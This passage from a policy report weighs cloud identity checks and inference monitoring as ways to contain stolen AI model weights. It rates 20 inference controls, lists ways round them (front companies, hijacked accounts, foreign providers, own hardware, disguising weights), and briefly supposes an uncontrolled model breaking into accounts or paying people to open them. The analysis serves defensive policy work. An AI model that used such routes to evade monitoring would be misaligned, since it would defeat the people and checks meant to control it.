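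The case is good evidence that a company can't set up identity checks for a mass-market service in one evening. Afterwards, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

It is much weaker evidence about KYC for rented chips. A cloud company has far fewer customers for large machines than Anthropic has users, and it can check each customer before renting it a machine. Nationality is also a poor guide to who has stolen weights. A cloud company would mostly want to know whether the customer exists, who owns it and whether it has a plausible reason to rent the chips. Banks already ask businesses such questions. The difficulty would return if governments wanted cloud companies to identify their customers' customers, because an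 inference provider may have millions of users.

Anthropic could obey the order by switching the models off because it ran them on machines it controlled, but a stolen copy would have kept running.

The order also had drawbacks that a KYC regime might share. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call it the first American export control on an AI model itself and think it damaged trust in American AI around the world. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised them as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as a response to the order. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the order can have affected only the timing and the advertising. Still, their main worry seems reasonable. Customers who fear losing access overnight have reason to prefer models they can run themselves,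 and cloud checks don't cover a model that runs on a company's own hardware.

They also argue that banning foreigners would lock most engineers at American labs out of their own models, because up to 70% of the technical staff were born abroad. That overstates the effect, since many people born abroad have become American citizens. But a pause that restricted access by nationality would probably still exclude many of the people who know how to keep the models safe.

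The legal basis was uncertain too. For years the bureau had held that foreigners' use of software on an American server was not an export, provided they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology, but the June order treated such use as an export. A government that wants to rely on identity checks after an escape should settle in advance which law allows it to require them.

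### Ansari's ratings of inference controls

Ansari looked beyond identity checks and rated 20 ways of controlling inference on nearly the same four-step scale as the earlier study of hardware. The methods are for monitoring what models do, verifying claims about them, or enforcing rules. For 15 of the 20, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially.

This is less encouraging than it sounds. The top rating, "currently deployable", means only that the technology exists in commercial use. A provider may use it to bill customers or catch spam, and it might fail against someone who was trying hard to defeat it. Ansari therefore also considered four kinds of adversary, each at three levels of capability:

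- the developer who trained the model
- the deployer who runs it
- the user who sends it questions
- the person who retrains it or builds other software around it

The favourable ratings hold if the deployer cooperates and the adversary is a user of low or medium capability. No control was adequate against a highly capable deployer such as a state.

Someone with escaped weights is the worst case on this list for a regulator. They run the model themselves, so they can lie about which model it is and retrain it. Ansari finds that retraining removes controls built into a model, such as refusals of dangerous requests, while controls outside the model can survive. KYC is an outside control, because the cloud company still knows the name on the account and can turn off the machines, whatever the user has done to the weights.

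The individual ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two. A standard measure of agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) came to 0.74, or 0.53 if every disagreement counts equally, but seven items are too few for either figure to mean much. The evidence also comes from only four commercial vendors, and the ratings don't cover models run on people's own computers.

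The conclusion about states depends much less on fine judgements. A state that owns the data centre runs the machines that would have to do the monitoring, so none of the 20 controls is likely to work against it.

Ansari also points out that earlier rules based on training compute do not cover inference. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose a systemic risk, and the revoked American order required reports above 10^26, but neither limited how much anyone could run a model. The American rule of November 2026, published two months after the study, however, counts the computing power a customer receives.

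### Ways around the checks

A criminal can give a false name or rent through a front company. Such deception can work even when the seller has few customers and the orders are huge. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the chipmaker TSMC produced nearly three million units of a processor for the Chinese design firm Sophgo. The chips ended up with Huawei, which had been under a strict American export ban since 2020. If TSMC could miss a diversion of that size, a cloud company will surely miss some rentals of two machines.

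A thief can also use somebody else's account. Criminals often break into companies' cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense, and they could run a stolen model the same way. The cloud company would see a customer it had already verified. A model running without human control might also break into an account, or pay a person to open one for it. Sudden changes in an account's use would be a useful warning, perhaps more useful than the original identity check.

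A rule that required customer checks only for rentals of 760 or more H100s would miss the small group entirely, and even a threshold of 16 would miss a group that rented one eight-chip machine and ran a compressed model. The simplest remedy is to check the identity of every customer who rents AI chips, as the 2024 proposal would have done for foreigners. This would inconvenience students and hobbyists, but much less than having to register hardware or share their data. It would also leave a record for the police, which might deter people whom the price would not.

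The group could then go to the least careful provider in any country without such rules. Distance matters little for inference, because the questions and answers are short texts that can travel around the world in well under a second. A pause coalition could refuse to sell chips to countries that tolerate such providers, much as the American government now threatens countries that tolerate evasion of its rule. This would affect those countries' future chip supply more than the chips they already have.

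The group could also buy its own machines, such as the Mac Studios that run a compressed K3, without involving a cloud company. KYC would still keep the group from cheaply running the full-quality model at high speed, as it would need to for several break-ins at once.

| Holder of the weights | What KYC could do | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Small group | Deter some renters and help the police afterwards, if the rules cover single machines | Own computers, a stolen account or a foreign provider |
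| Company or criminal organisation | Make 1,000 chips hard to rent unnoticed | Front companies and many separate rentals |
| State | Very little | Its own data centres |

KYC therefore seems most useful against the company with 1,000 chips, the holder for whom hardware limits also matter most. The company would need those chips for months to automate AI research, which would give a cloud provider time to notice. Its experiments would also be harder than ordinary inference to spread over many small rentals, because at least some of them need large clusters.

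### Could a cloud company recognise a stolen model?

KYC would be much stronger if cloud companies could also tell what their customers were running. The table lists the information they could examine, from least to most intrusive.

| Information | What it could reveal | How a thief could hide it | Cost to lawful customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours | Unusually heavy use | Several accounts or providers | Small, since it is already on the bill |
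| Power, memory and network use | Roughly what size and type of model is running | Making one model look like another, at some cost in speed | Reveals some business information |
| Files and weights | Probably the model itself | Encryption and protected hardware | Exposes customers' own models |
| Questions and answers | What the model is doing | Encryption and protected hardware | Exposes everything users type |

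Patterns of power and network use could narrow the search. A model with 896 experts, like K3, probably moves data between chips differently from an ordinary model. But K3 and its further-trained version, K3.1 Pro, have the same design and size, so they would look almost identical from outside. If one were allowed and the other forbidden, these patterns would not help tell them apart.

False alarms are another problem, because stolen models would be rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one rental in 100,000 runs the stolen model, and that a test catches 99% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The test would then flag about 1,000 innocent rentals for every one that runs the stolen model. A cloud company could use the test to decide which accounts to investigate, but not to cut anyone off automatically.

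Examining the weights would be far more accurate. Compression and light retraining defeat a cryptographic fingerprint, but they change most weights only slightly, so a program that compared the weights directly would still find a strong resemblance to the original. A thief could rearrange the model's internal parts without changing its answers, for example by swapping two experts and adjusting the router to match. To detect this, the program would have to compare properties that don't depend on the order of the parts. Even then, it would miss a smaller model distilled from the stolen one, because that model has entirely new weights.

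To make the comparison, every cloud company would need information about the stolen model. The developer could send them a short numerical summary, enough to recognise the weights but not to rebuild them. Sending full copies would be too risky, since any of them could also escape. Using a summary seems feasible, though regulators would want to test the method against people trying to fool it before relying on it.

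Inspectors can check a model offered to the public without access to the machine it runs on, by buying answers like any customer and comparing them with the original model's. This would help find an inference provider selling a stolen model under another name, but not a group using the model privately.

Protected hardware would defeat this inspection of weights. Providers could refuse to rent it for AI, but then hospitals and banks would lose a good way to protect their data. It might be better to use the hardware's own attestation, in which the machine proves that it has loaded a model from an approved list without revealing the questions or answers to the provider. As with locked chips, somebody would have to approve every altered model, and the list would also have to include customers' private models without revealing them.

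Reading users' questions and the model's answers would be the most direct way to find misuse, and the most harmful to privacy. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on it lags behind the technology. Anthropic already keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable, to study jailbreaks, and admits that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Those customers chose a service that the developer runs, whereas many people who rent bare chips do so to keep their data away from everyone else.

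Requiring a court order could limit the intrusion. The cloud company would look inside a machine only if the account was already suspicious, perhaps because of a false address or a sudden jump in use, and a judge agreed. This rule would be sensible for a company that rents 1,000 chips for months, but a customer carrying out a 14-hour break-in would probably finish and close the account before the judge read the request.
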